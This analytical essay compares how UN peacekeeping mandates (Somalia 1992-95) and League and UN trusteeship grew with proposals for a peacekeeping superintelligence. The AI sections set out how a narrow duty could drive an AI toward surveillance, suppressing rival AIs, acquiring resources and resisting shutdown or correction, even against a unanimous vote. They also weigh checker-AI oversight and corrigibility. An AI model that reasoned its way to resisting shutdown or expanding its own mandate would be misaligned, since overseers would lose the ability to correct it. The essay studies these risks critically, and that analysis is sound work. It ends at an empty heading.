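# Keeping a powerful intervener's mandate limited: peacekeeping, trusteeship and proposals for a peacekeeping AI

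## What a limited mandate is and how it can grow

A mandate is a written statement of what an outside body may do among people who did not create that body. It sets the body's tasks, its territory, the means it may use and how long it may stay. The United Nations has sent observers, soldiers and administrators abroad under such mandates since 1948. Some did what their mandates allowed and went home, while others took over more and more of the work of government or are still there.

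The same problem arises in AI safety, where some writers want a night-watchman AI, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly all tasks) whose only job would be to prevent large-scale violence and catastrophe. People would govern themselves in everything else. It is unclear what would keep the AI to that job, because prevention has no obvious limit. Seizing weapons can prevent a war, but sometimes closing a radio station or keeping a particular politician out of a cabinet can too, and an intervener that takes prevention seriously has a reason to do each of these things.

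Nobody has built a peacekeeping AI, so the evidence has to come from human interveners, of whom peacekeepers and international administrators are probably the nearest case. They held power over strangers under written terms set by a distant overseer, usually with a promise to leave. The documents survive, so we can compare those terms with what happened. The analogy with AI is imperfect, though. A UN commander relies on soldiers whom governments can withdraw and money that others must approve, and is no more intelligent than the diplomats overseeing the mission. A superintelligence might not need anyone else's soldiers and might understand its mandate better than the people who wrote it. It might also lack some of the motives that led human missions to expand, such as anger over dead comrades.

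### How the Security Council writes a mandate

A UN mandate is normally a resolution of the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for peace and security. It needs nine votes to pass, with no vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). *Implementing Security Council Mandates* (2025), a UN training text, describes a mandate as often a political compromise and also as a legal document that binds both the UN and the host state. These descriptions are in tension because diplomats can agree on a phrase while disagreeing about what it means, which leaves somebody in the field to decide what it requires.

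Under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, the Council can urge the parties to a dispute to settle it peacefully. Under Chapter VII, once it has found a threat to international peace, it can take binding measures, including force, whether or not the parties consent. The Charter does not mention peacekeeping, which developed between the two. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that peacekeeping is nicknamed "Chapter VI and a half" and explains it as a way around the veto, which kept blocking action under Chapter VII. In practice the Council does not apply these labels strictly. According to UN Peacekeeping, the UN's own guide to its operations, the Council has never invoked Chapter VI, and it cites Chapter VII partly to show political resolve. Citing Chapter VII also does not settle how much force soldiers use. Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, gives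 more weight to the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may shoot, than to the language of the mandate.

Most present-day mandates have an end date, commonly six months or a year away, and the Council has to vote again to keep the mission going. The expiry rule determines what happens if it does not vote, and the veto makes this rule very important. If the mandate lapses by default, any one permanent member can end the mission by blocking its renewal, whereas if the mandate continues by default, any one of them can prolong the mission by blocking a decision to end it.

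The Council has no army of its own, so it relies on troops that governments lend and can recall. UN members pay for the UN's own missions in fixed shares. The American share was 31 percent in 1992, according to *The Effort to Save Somalia* (Poole, 2005), an official history written for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. A coalition that acts with the Council's permission but under its own command normally pays its own costs.

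### From watching to governing

The lightest kind of mission is monitoring. In 1948 the Council sent unarmed observers to watch the truce after the first Arab-Israeli war and report violations, and a year later it did the same in Kashmir. Missions this narrow can still last a long time. Peter, in a history of UN peacekeeping, points out that both still existed seven decades later, with orders to stay out of internal affairs and leave the conflict itself to others.

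Classic peacekeeping puts armed troops between two sides that have agreed to have them there. Dag Hammarskjöld, then UN Secretary-General, set out its principles in 1958: consent, limited use of force, and no interference in the host's internal affairs. Enforcement drops the first two, so troops may fight parties who never agreed to their presence. It therefore needs authorization under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

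In international administration, outsiders govern. Sicilianos's legal report *L'administration territoriale par les Nations Unies* includes both cases where an international body replaces the state and cases where it supervises a state that keeps its usual powers. The parties may agree to the arrangement, or the Security Council may impose it under Chapter VII, but Sicilianos holds that it should be temporary either way. An administrator may have executive authority, meaning the power to make law, appoint and dismiss officials or use force directly. The UN ran West New Guinea this way from October 1962 to April 1963, between Dutch and Indonesian rule.

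Scholars often group peacekeeping missions into generations, from Cold War ceasefire monitors to the enforcement missions that became common after 1999. Hellmüller, Lobjoy and Tan (2022), in *Beyond Generations*, object that missions did not develop in that order. Some missions of the 1990s only helped to end violence, and the UN was already building state institutions in the Congo in the 1960s. They sort missions by aim instead. A minimalist mission tries to end violence, a moderate one also tries to establish decent government, and a maximalist one tries to address the root causes of the conflict.

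An intervener with the most modest aim can still have overwhelming power, however, as advocates of a night-watchman AI envisage. Its mandate can expand by adding tasks, powers, territory or time, and an increase in one need not bring the others. This can happen because the overseer formally decides to enlarge the mandate or because somebody interprets the existing text more broadly.

### Somalia, 1992-93

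All of this happened in Somalia in little more than a year. The dictator Siad Barre fled the capital, Mogadishu, in January 1991. Clan militias fought over what remained, and in the drought that followed, armed gangs stole food and used it as money. The UN started small and with local agreement. According to UN Peacekeeping, the two main rivals in Mogadishu, Ali Mahdi and Mohammed Farah Aideed, signed letters in March 1992 on how to monitor a ceasefire. In April the Security Council set up an operation called UNOSOM and asked for fifty observers. According to the record of the UN Security Council (1992), both factions accepted a security force of 500 a few months later.

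The looting of relief supplies continued, and on 3 December 1992 the UN Security Council turned to Chapter VII in *Resolution 794* (1992). It authorised an American-led coalition, soon named UNITAF, to use "all necessary means" to establish "a secure environment for humanitarian relief operations", and set no end date.

The phrase "secure environment" could be read broadly or narrowly. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the Secretary-General, thought it required disarming the factions throughout the country, including the north, where a breakaway government ruled and the Americans saw no humanitarian need. According to The New York Review of Books, he also considered a civil administration and a police force essential to it. President George H. W. Bush's administration took it to mean only that food got through. The narrow reading prevailed because the Americans commanded the troops, and their generals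 resisted broadening it. Under a planning order of 2 December, Poole writes, the force was to disarm, as necessary, anyone who interfered with relief. General Joseph Hoar, who headed the regional command, protested, and the instruction was removed four days later.

UNITAF stayed narrow partly by leaving broader tasks to its successor. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted the coalition's job small and the UN operation's mandate very broad, including nation-building and a police force. American agencies then drafted *Resolution 814*, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously on 26 March 1993. The new operation, UNOSOM II, had Chapter VII powers and was to keep order throughout Somalia, continue disarmament and help re-establish "national and regional institutions and civil administration in the entire country". The UN operation thus gained tasks, powers and territory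 through an open, formal decision. Its capacity did not grow to match, and when it took over from UNITAF on 4 May, its headquarters had 22 percent of its authorised staff.

A month later, the UN Security Council interpreted the mandate more broadly. On 5 June, UN teams inspected Aideed's weapons stores, one of which shared a site with his radio station, and his militia then ambushed Pakistani troops and killed twenty-four of them. The Council adopted *Resolution 837* (1993) the next day. On its face, the central paragraph grants no new power. It "reaffirms" that the Secretary-General already had authority under Resolution 814 to take all necessary measures against those responsible, including their arrest, detention, trial and punishment. But the text of Resolution 814 does not mention UN troops arresting anyone. The closest it comes is help for the Somali police in prosecuting violations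 of humanitarian law, although it also adopts, by reference, some thirty paragraphs of a report by the Secretary-General. Resolution 837 was a formal decision written as an interpretation, so it is not always easy to tell whether a mandate has grown by decision or by interpretation.

Officials in the field again interpreted the mandate more broadly. Powell had asked that the resolution not name Aideed, and the drafters left his name out. On 17 June Jonathan Howe, the retired American admiral who headed UNOSOM II, declared Aideed an outlaw anyway, after consulting UN headquarters, and posted a reward of $25,000. In July American helicopters and troops attacked one of Aideed's command centres and killed elders of his clan. In August 440 American special operations personnel arrived to catch him. On 3 October their hunt ended in a battle that killed eighteen American soldiers.

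The fourth kind of growth, in time, came when the rule for leaving changed. In May President Clinton had approved planning for the American combat reserve to leave during the summer. On 27 August Defense Secretary Les Aspin announced that it would stay until the violence in Mogadishu had ended, the factions had surrendered their heavy weapons and a national police force was at work in the major towns. This replaced a rough date with an exit condition, a state of affairs that must come about before the intervener leaves, and nobody could say when Somalia would meet it.

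Early in September Hoar warned Powell of "additional mission creep", and the phrase caught on. A year later the Los Angeles Times, in *Haiti Clashes Raise 'Mission Creep' Fear* (1994), described it as a kind of "unconscious expansion" of the troops' role and gave Somalia as the example. "Unconscious" seems wrong for much of what happened there, since the largest expansion was a resolution that American officials had gone over line by line. Poole argues more convincingly that whether a step counted as creep depended on how officials defined the mission at the time, and that they kept redefining it.

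UNOSOM II's mandate later shrank. In November 1993 the UN Security Council (1993) suspended further arrests while a commission of inquiry did its work. In February 1994, according to UN Peacekeeping, the Council removed coercive methods from the mandate, and the mission left Somalia in March 1995.

### Six questions for any intervention

The missions and administrations of the past century differ so much that a common set of questions makes them easier to compare. The questions follow, with the answers for Somalia.

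1. Who could widen the mandate? In law, only the Council. In practice a great deal depended on who held the pen. The United States drafted Resolution 814, and Pakistan's representative was the prime mover behind Resolution 837, which went from first draft to adoption in about a day. Neither Powell nor his deputy could later recall having seen the final text.

2. Who interpreted it? American generals did so for UNITAF, and Howe did so for UNOSOM II. They read in opposite directions, and the difference owed more to what each wanted than to the wording. The generals wanted to get out. Howe believed that removing one man would make "all the difference in the world".

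3. What was the expiry rule? Resolution 794 would have run on until somebody ended it. Under Resolution 814 the mandate lapsed on 31 October 1993 unless the Council renewed it, and the Secretary-General had to report at least every ninety days. The deadline forced the Council to look again, but the Council kept the mission going for another seventeen months.

4. Who judged the work done? UNITAF's own commander reported in January 1993 that its mission in the south was complete. Boutros-Ghali, whose organisation would inherit the job, had wanted international control of the factions' heavy weapons across the whole country first. Nobody ever declared UNOSOM II's work finished. The Secretary-General told the Council that outsiders "cannot impose peace", according to *UN peace-keepers to withdraw by end of March 1995*, and the Council simply fixed a last date.

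5. Who controlled money and force? UNITAF cost the Pentagon $692.2 million, none of which the UN could repay, and the Pentagon pressed for a quick handover for that reason. UNOSOM II depended on contingents that listened to their own capitals. After an offensive on 17 June the Pakistanis and Moroccans would not carry out another, and Paris ordered the French troops out of Mogadishu. By late September members of both parties in Congress were calling for an American withdrawal. This dependence on others was the strongest limit on the mission, but a clumsy one. It could stop UNOSOM II, and did, without ever steering it back to a smaller task.

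6. Could the people affected refuse or appeal? The factions agreed to the first observers and the first 500 troops, and Aideed agreed to UNITAF's entry, but under Chapter VII the Council no longer needed anyone's agreement. Somalia's representative could attend the meeting on Resolution 814 but had no vote. Courts offered little prospect of an appeal. Even where the UN governs a territory outright, Sicilianos finds no court, local or international, with jurisdiction to decide whether it has kept to its mandate. The Council did order the inquiry into the events of 1993, but the UN at first kept the report from the public, and the Los Angeles Times, in *A Red-Faced United Nations Keeps Lid on Somalia Report*, described Council members having to read it in a closed room. The refusal that counted was Aideed's, and he made it with weapons, which is the one kind of refusal that an AI charged with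 preventing violence would be there to stop.

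## Proposals for an AI that only keeps the peace

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building an AI somewhat more intelligent than humans and putting it in charge of the world's safety for up to 200 years. He argued that technology was making mass destruction easier, that governments were too slow to monitor it, and that its development could not be stopped. An "AI Nanny" seemed to him easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably treat people well, which nobody knew how to make. It would delay the Singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows, while people worked out how to make it go well.

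Goertzel imagined the nanny as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would suppress any technology that threatened its work. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and it would be open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it was misreading its goals. He also wanted it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, so even this early version had a mandate that went beyond keeping the peace.

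One of the nanny's goals was to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure that Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary. However, somebody would have to build that AI while the nanny was suppressing threatening technologies. Goertzel's later academic paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), describes a nanny that either delays the Singularity until people understand how to bring it about safely or prevents it forever. The deadline had thus been replaced by either a condition for leaving or permanent control.

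Critics asked Goertzel what would happen if the designers specified the goals badly, since a nanny built to keep its goals would resist correction. He pointed to the nanny's duty to keep an open mind, admitted that it might misread that duty too, and asked people to compare the risk with the alternatives. According to *Nanny AI*, a short encyclopaedia entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, the nanny would not give researchers more time to work on those problems, because they would have to solve them before they could build it.

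### The night-watchman ASI

The 2025 essay *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* avoids that objection by assuming that people have basically learned to build AIs they can trust. An alignment researcher wrote it after a week's visit to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay also assumes that several countries, such as the US and China, are racing towards superintelligence, that conflict between them is escalating, and that superintelligence will arrive no more than a year or two after a time when people still make most important decisions without much help from AI.

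Such a world would be dangerous even if the AIs were trustworthy. If many people had powerful AIs, small groups could commit bioterrorism. If only a few did, a country that was falling behind might start a nuclear war before its enemy's lead became too large to overcome. The author therefore wants a leading country or coalition to build one AI to keep the peace, perhaps as the central part of a treaty between the US and China. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea, with almost the same name, in 2022.

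The name comes from the night-watchman state, which the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, preserves its own monopoly on force, and does little else. The essay applies this model to countries rather than individuals, so its watchman would leave ordinary murders and disputes to governments. It would help people in danger from their own government only if the danger were on the scale of a genocide.

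The author gives the watchman these duties:

- It prevents invasions, genocides, large-scale bioterrorism and similar catastrophes. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.
- It observes the world closely enough to do this, while intruding as little as possible.
- It stops other people from training superintelligences that could rival it, or audits those systems to make sure they are safe. It also improves itself, so that it can allow more and more capable AIs.
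- It resists attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that its founders agreed in advance.
- It stops countries from claiming large parts of space too early.
- It prevents other kinds of lock-in, such as a dictatorship that AI makes permanent.
- It prevents "underhanded negotiation tactics", including extortion that involves no violence.

The major powers would first negotiate these duties and write them into a specification, much like the documents AI companies write to set out how a model should behave. They would then need enough access to the training to check that the builders had used the agreed text and had not hidden a backdoor. The author thinks it is reasonable to hope for something about half as good as this, in which the powers mostly trust the process.

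One proposal is for a panel of humans, AIs or humans with AI assistants to decide unclear cases, rather like a court. Alternatively, the watchman could simulate a chosen panel and follow the agreement it would reach, or work out a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their power.

A consensus of the major powers could amend the watchman's duties or retire it. The author wants this to be difficult, and warns against naming the US and China in the text, since they may not matter much in a hundred years. These choices create two problems. The mandate continues unless all the major powers agree to end it, so any one of them that benefits from the watchman can keep it in place, just as a permanent member of the Security Council can prolong a mission that has no end date. And if the text names no countries, somebody has to decide which ones count as major powers, and if that is the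 watchman, it chooses its own overseers.

The proposal also includes variants for less favourable circumstances. Separate AIs could each take one job, such as stopping biological attacks or mediating between governments. If the US and China could not trust the same system, a Chinese watchman could oversee America and its allies while an American one oversaw everybody else. A single watchman could have branches, with one AI choosing actions, another checking that they fall within the mandate and a third carrying them out. If countries refused to give it enough force to stop an army, it could rely on diplomacy. If they did not fully trust AIs, they could sign a conventional treaty and build more powerful systems gradually, in full view of one another.

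The watchman is supposed to be transitional, but the proposal leaves what comes next to people with far better AI advisers than today's. Countries might, for example, form a world government, which the watchman would permit if nobody coerced them into it.

### AI 2040 and nightwatchmen on space probes

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that six researchers published in July 2026 as a recommendation, divides government between AIs and people. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the division in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Around 2040, once people are very certain that their AIs are aligned, they hand the AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer". Presidents still make day-to-day decisions, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses if someone attempts a coup and tries to launch them for no reason. The AI has to decide what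 counts as a coup and what counts as a good reason, so it has some say over the limits of its own authority.

Alexander writes that the team put the scenario's proposals for space in a supplement because they worried Washington policymakers would find auctions of galaxies too strange. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical essay, describes some of these proposals. People would receive claims to resources in space and could sell them, possibly after a waiting period. The supplement also considers releasing the resources in stages, with a tenth now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a millennium. It suggests, in a single sentence, that every probe sent to another star might carry a nightwatchman ASI to enforce these claims by stopping the new colony from seizing what belongs to others.

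In August, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) turned that sentence into a full proposal to put an enforcer in every settled star system before anyone does harm. Forethought notes that past empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months. News of an attack on a distant galaxy might take millions of years to reach its neighbours, so no central government could punish the aggressor in time.

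Forethought worries that settlers might burn up the energy of whole stars in a race to claim more of them, or that a cruel civilisation might create suffering on an enormous scale. Somebody might also trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, estimates about a 25 percent chance that this is possible. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* makes the underlying argument that, with perhaps hundreds of thousands of independent civilisations, even a small chance of each one causing such a disaster adds up to near certainty over time.

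Each nightwatchman would keep a decisive military advantage over its colony. It would monitor heavy industry, new superintelligences and the use of computing power, and would let no probe leave without a copy of the nightwatchman aboard. Settlers could also ask it to enforce contracts with people in other star systems, who could otherwise cheat for millions of years before anyone found out. Forethought adds that it would "maybe" collect taxes and spend them on public goods such as research or defence against aliens. It would accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a universal vote. In July the nightwatchman's only job was to protect property in space. Less than two months later it had several more, possibly including tax collection. There is a sensible reason for each addition, as there was for most of the additions in Somalia.

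Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could eventually switch themselves off, after people have settled every reachable star system and ideally once the galaxies have drifted so far apart that a disaster in one cannot affect another. The proposal sets no date, and only the nightwatchmen would be in a position to judge whether these conditions had been met. Forethought also concedes that the risk of mass suffering would remain after the switch-off. Preventing such suffering is part of the nightwatchmen's mandate, so they would have a reason to stay on.

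Forethought supports the plan only if people can get strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce the narrow code and nothing else, and would probably oppose it otherwise. It expects that engineers will eventually be able to build provably secure AIs with precisely specified remits. But proving that an AI follows its code does not make the code narrow. Somebody still has to define "astronomical suffering", and even if the guarantee prevents the mandate from expanding through interpretation, a vote can still add new prohibitions.

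Forethought calls the proposal a lock-in event and wants people to decide on the code only after careful reflection. Correcting a mistake later would be hard because distant settlements will eventually stop receiving messages from the centre. A commenter on *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested first increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time within the solar system to see what goes wrong.

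### How a narrow duty becomes a wide one

Suppose a watchman has one instruction, to prevent large-scale violence and catastrophe, and no interest in power for its own sake. Most of the duties in these proposals follow from that instruction, though some need an extra assumption.

1. The watchman needs surveillance. To stop an attack before it happens, it has to know about the attack in advance. Satellites can show an army massing at a border, but a terrorist can work in an ordinary laboratory, so the cheaper the weapons become, the further the watchman has to look. The task requires this and sets no upper limit on it.

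2. It needs more force than anyone it may have to stop. The task requires this too, unless the founders choose the version that relies on diplomacy and accept that some wars will happen.

3. It has to control rival AIs. An equally powerful superintelligence could shield an aggressor, so the watchman must either block its training or inspect it. This follows directly from the need for superior force. It also gives a peacekeeper authority over a whole industry, including the many AIs that have nothing to do with war.

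4. It improves itself. Here the task alone is not quite enough. If its ban on rivals were watertight, a watchman that never improved could keep the peace by holding every other AI below its own level for ever. Goertzel chose roughly this, with a strong inhibition against rapid self-improvement, and accepted the cost for 200 years. The author of the night-watchman essay wants other AIs to advance, partly because countries might refuse to join otherwise, so the watchman has to advance ahead of them.

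5. It acquires resources. Self-improvement takes chips and electricity, but the watchman does not have to earn them itself. Governments could vote it a budget, as UN members do for peacekeeping. The essay's author has no firm view and suggests that it might take part in the world economy. This would remove the kind of limit that worked best in Somalia, where the mission depended on other people's money and troops. The watchman would have a good argument for independence, though, because a government planning a war would want to cut its budget first.

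6. It resists shutdown. Anyone planning a war would also want to switch the watchman off, so the task requires it to resist unauthorised attempts. The exception for agreed procedures does not follow from the task. If the watchman expects a war after its retirement, its instruction gives it a reason to resist even a unanimous vote, or to find fault with how the vote took place. The exception has to come from corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction or shutdown even when it could resist, and designers would have to build that in separately.

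Goertzel considered a related argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that any AI would seek resources and power. He replied that this applied to AIs competing with others of similar strength, and that the nanny would have no such competitors. But the nanny could keep it that way only by suppressing competitors, a duty Goertzel had written into its goals. The steps above require only a task and people who could interfere with it, even if the AI has no competitors and no wish to rule.

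How intrusive the watchman becomes depends largely on how much failure people will tolerate. A watchman that only has to prevent most wars can leave many laboratories alone. Forethought sets a far higher standard than any government has set for UN peacekeepers. It wants nightwatchmen so reliable that even one failure, in any civilisation at any time, is unlikely, and it accepts that the surveillance would probably be fairly extensive.

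The remaining duties are additions to peacekeeping. The essay's case for stopping early claims to space starts from an imaginary treaty of 1700, in which England gives up its claims in Canada in return for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. People today would rightly reject the treaty, because its signatories did not speak for later generations or understand what they were giving away. This is a good argument about fairness, but it has little to do with war. A commenter on the essay thought the duty unnecessary because other countries would ignore such a claim, as most of the world ignored the treaty by which Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered lands. That seems right for claims made only on paper, but not for claims backed by self-replicating probes, which may be impossible to reverse.

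Real claims may be harder to classify. *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (Dinner, 2026) reported that the US president had asserted a right to develop and settle the solar system under American law. The solar system is a tiny part of the reachable universe, but it is the only part anyone can reach soon. The essay acknowledges that it has no worked-out account of when space should become open to claims, so the watchman or its panel would have to supply one.

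Preventing permanent dictatorship is a larger addition, because the watchman would have to judge how countries govern themselves, which it is supposed to leave alone. Policing negotiation would expand its mandate even further. The proposal's example is an American threat to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. To stop such threats, the watchman would have to follow diplomatic talks and decide which kinds of pressure are fair. As a commenter pointed out, most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, since they use one side's leverage over the other.

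### Taiwan, secession and genocide

Even without these additions, somebody has to decide what counts as aggression. One commenter on the night-watchman essay asked what the watchman would do if Beijing sent police to Taiwan to arrest people. This is something like an invasion if Taiwan is a separate country, and law enforcement if it is part of China. The watchman would be taking a side whether it stopped the police or did nothing.

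The author would settle the question in advance, by negotiation. If China refused to join on any other terms, the specification might explicitly allow China to invade Taiwan, which the author calls sad but perhaps necessary. The author's precedent is the US Constitution, whose framers compromised over the slave trade because the states wanted a union more than any particular terms. That precedent is not entirely encouraging, because the enslaved people had no part in the bargain and the union fell into civil war within seventy-five years.

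The same commenter imagined a state that begins a genocide against a regional minority, which then tries to secede. The watchman would have to intervene, since genocide is on its list, but it would be hard to decide when. Before the killing reaches the scale of a genocide, there may be few signs beyond discriminatory laws, hostile broadcasts and new militias, all of which are internal affairs. If the minority takes up arms at that stage, the watchman has to decide whether the minority is defending itself or starting a war.

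A panel could help with cases like these if it had time to hear them, but an invasion may be over in days. A simulated panel would be fast enough, but the watchman would then be interpreting its own mandate, and people would have no easy way to check that the simulation was faithful. The other suggestion, a bargain weighted by each party's power, would give a persecuted minority almost no say.

Another commenter hoped that an AI might be an impartial judge nobody could sway, which would make vague rules less dangerous, but then doubted it because powerful countries have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when they were available. In Somalia the generals and the admiral read similar words in opposite ways because they wanted different things. An AI might have no goal except to follow the text, but the text would still be a compromise between governments that meant different things by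 it.

### Bargaining without war

Countries negotiate today knowing that war is possible if talks fail. One of the essay's commenters argued that without that possibility, a great deal depends on the default outcome when countries can't agree. On Earth, the default could be that everyone keeps what they have now. Space has no similar default because nobody owns anything there yet, so the founders might have to settle ownership before creating the watchman, even though the watchman was meant to let them postpone such questions. A major power that expected to do worse under the new default than without a watchman would refuse to join.

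The commenter thought that the gains from peace might be large enough to make a compromise worthwhile, which seems plausible for a country like China if it is losing the race. But a rule that everyone keeps what they have favours whoever holds disputed territory when the AI starts enforcing it, and gives them little reason to negotiate. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* similarly argues that if people can sell their claims to space, the rich will buy them up, and an enforcer of property rights will then protect that inequality for ever. It proposes banning such sales, or leaving most of space unallocated so that later generations can share it out by other means.

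The rule against underhanded tactics makes more sense because countries that can no longer threaten war will probably use blackmail, propaganda and economic pressure more. The peacekeeping AI would be partly responsible for this, so people would reasonably expect it to help. Whoever lost out under the frozen arrangement would also press it to arbitrate. A strict peacekeeper could refuse to do either, but it would then be enforcing a settlement it had no authority to improve.

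### Who watches the watchman

Several commenters on the night-watchman essay did not believe that a machine could control the world's weapons and still leave people alone. One called a global monopoly on violence alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, and preferred several watchmen with separate territories, so that people could move to the territory they liked. Another argued that training an AI to be a good watchman would probably give it other values too, so no country could count on it to be neutral.

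In a discussion of surveillance, one commenter observed that a human inspector who searches a house for bioweapons cannot forget whatever else they see there, but people could wipe an AI inspector's memory of everything except its report. Another commenter replied that once governments had a precedent for these searches, they would be tempted to use them for other purposes. Memory wiping addresses the worry about leaks, but whoever controls the inspector could still change what it looks for.

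The proposal's main safeguard after launch is to divide the work, with one AI checking that another's plans fall within the mandate. This could catch many errors if the AIs do not share faults. Forethought describes the trade-off for its probes. If all the nightwatchmen have the same design, one bug could affect every colony, but the more designs there are, the more likely it is that at least one has a dangerous flaw. For AIs that check each other on Earth, different designs are probably better, because a faulty checker does less harm when the others can overrule it.

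If China and the United States each had a peacekeeping AI of equal strength, each AI would be an outside check on the other. But neither could be sure of stopping the other's sponsor, and a fight between them might be the war that both exist to prevent. A single peacekeeping AI would have made sure that nobody had the force to compel it, so even a unanimous decision to retire it would depend on its cooperation. Its founders could inspect its training without that cooperation, but they would have to do most of the inspection before anyone had seen it handle a real dispute.

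## League of Nations mandates and UN trusteeship, 1920-1994

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had to oversee interveners it could not remove by force. After the First World War, the victorious Allies shared out fourteen territories they had conquered from Germany and the Ottoman Empire. Seven governments ruled these territories under League mandates, on condition that they govern for the inhabitants' benefit. The UN continued a revised version of the system, called trusteeship, until the last territory left it in 1994.

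The League's mandate system borrowed from private law, in which a trustee controls property but has to use it for somebody else, and a guardian decides for a child until the child grows up. Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the League's founding treaty, draws on both. It calls the well-being of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" a "sacred trust of civilization" and puts "advanced nations" in charge of their "tutelage". But people under a mandate had no court to go to, whereas the beneficiary of an ordinary trust can ask a court to replace a bad trustee. Mandates also had no fixed end date, unlike a guardianship, which ends when the child reaches a set age.

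The historian Susan Pedersen, whose book *The Guardians* (2015) covers all fourteen mandated territories, told Shenk in *Booked* that the powers occupying Germany's colonies all wanted to annex them. American opposition and a worldwide revolt against colonial rule made annexation impossible, so the powers kept control and accepted some supervision. When the United States then stayed out of the League, most of them hoped the supervision would quietly disappear. They agreed to start reporting only after League officials pressed them and South Africa caused an outcry by crushing an uprising in South West Africa, now Namibia.

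### Classes A, B and C

Article 22 sorted the territories by their supposed stage of development. Class A consisted of former Ottoman lands such as Iraq, Syria and Palestine. The Covenant provisionally recognised these as independent nations and limited the trustee to giving them advice and assistance "until such time as they are able to stand alone". It also required that their wishes be a principal consideration in choosing the trustee. Syrians told an American commission in 1919 that they did not want France, but France still became their trustee.

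In class B, which covered most of Germany's African colonies, the trustee had full executive authority but had to suppress the slave trade and the traffic in arms and liquor. It could not build military bases, and it could train the inhabitants as soldiers only for policing and local defence. It also had to give all League members equal access to trade. In class C, made up of South West Africa and various Pacific islands, the trustee could apply its own laws and govern the territory as an "integral" part of its own country. The protections for the inhabitants still applied, but the equal-trade rule did not.

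The Covenant set an exit condition only for class A mandates. It set none for classes B and C, which gave the administering power more control, and South Africa later took full advantage of this in South West Africa. Mandates in all three classes would continue unless someone decided to end them.

### Reports, petitions and visits

Each trustee sent the League an annual report, which a Permanent Mandates Commission examined before advising the League Council, the League's executive body. The commissioners sat as individual experts, though most were former colonial officials. They could not visit the territories. Article 22 gave the inhabitants no right of petition. The League added one in 1923, but inhabitants had to send their petitions through the government they were complaining about. The Commission did not hear petitioners in person, so most of its information about a trustee came from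 that trustee.

The Commission also had no way to enforce its advice. The League Council normally needed unanimity, and a trustee could vote on matters concerning its own territory. The Commission therefore had to rely on publicity. For most of the League's life, the full Assembly debated its findings with the press watching. According to the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015), another interview with Pedersen, these debates stopped in 1934, and only the Council reviewed the findings after that.

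Germany, which joined the League in 1926, was the most demanding overseer. As Pedersen explained to Shenk, the German Foreign Ministry had concluded that it could not get its colonies back, so it tried to ensure that nobody else profited from them. It insisted that the trustees were not sovereign, that trade must be open to all and that the territories should become independent as soon as possible. Its officials admitted privately that they would have argued differently if Germany had still had colonies. Supervision improved when one of the supervisors had a grievance, but a mandate can hardly provide for such a motive.

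The UN's founders changed both the aims of the mandate system and how it worked. Article 76 of the UN Charter commits every trustee to the territory's "progressive development towards self-government or independence", taking account of what its people want. The League Covenant had offered the prospect of independence only to class A mandates. But Article 76 lists international peace and security first, and the Charter let a trustee use a territory's facilities and volunteer forces for that purpose, whereas the League had prohibited bases. Joining was voluntary, and no government put any of its ordinary colonies into the system. The United Nations (2020) estimates that about 750 million people lived in dependent territories in 1945, but only eleven territories came under trusteeship, ten of them former mandates. Changing the terms for any territory required the agreement of the "states directly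 concerned", which in practice gave the trustee a veto over changes to its own mandate.

The UN replaced the League's commission of experts with a Trusteeship Council made up of governments. Under Chapter XIII of the Charter, half its members administered trust territories and half did not. It decided by majority, so the trustees could block criticism if they voted together. Unlike the League's commission, the Council could send people to inspect the territories, but only at times agreed with the trustee.

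The visits made a difference. In 1954 a mission to East Africa suggested that Tanganyika, the mainland of today's Tanzania, could govern itself within twenty to twenty-five years. Britain objected to any timetable, but Tanganyika became independent seven years after the mission.

Petitioning had become easier too, and the Council received more petitions than it could handle. The United Nations' *Article 87*, a record of the Council's practice in the mid-1950s, describes a visiting mission to French-run Cameroon in 1955. France had just dissolved several political organisations there, and the mission refused communications that came through them. People sent these on to New York, mostly in large packages, leaving officials with some 35,000 unsorted communications. The Council appointed Australia and India to go through them. The Council accepted about 500 as individual complaints and treated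 nearly all the rest as general comment, to be considered at Cameroon's next annual review.

The Trusteeship Council improved on the League, which had never heard petitioners in person. Over four sessions in this period, fourteen people or groups asked to speak to the Council, and it agreed to hear six. But France could still weaken a petition by outlawing the organisation that sent it, and the UN's letters to the dissolved organisations came back as undeliverable. On a proposal from Belgium, itself a trustee, the Council's petitions committee voted four to two to leave the petitioners out of its resolutions on their petitions and to note what France had said instead.

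### Iraq: a test of readiness

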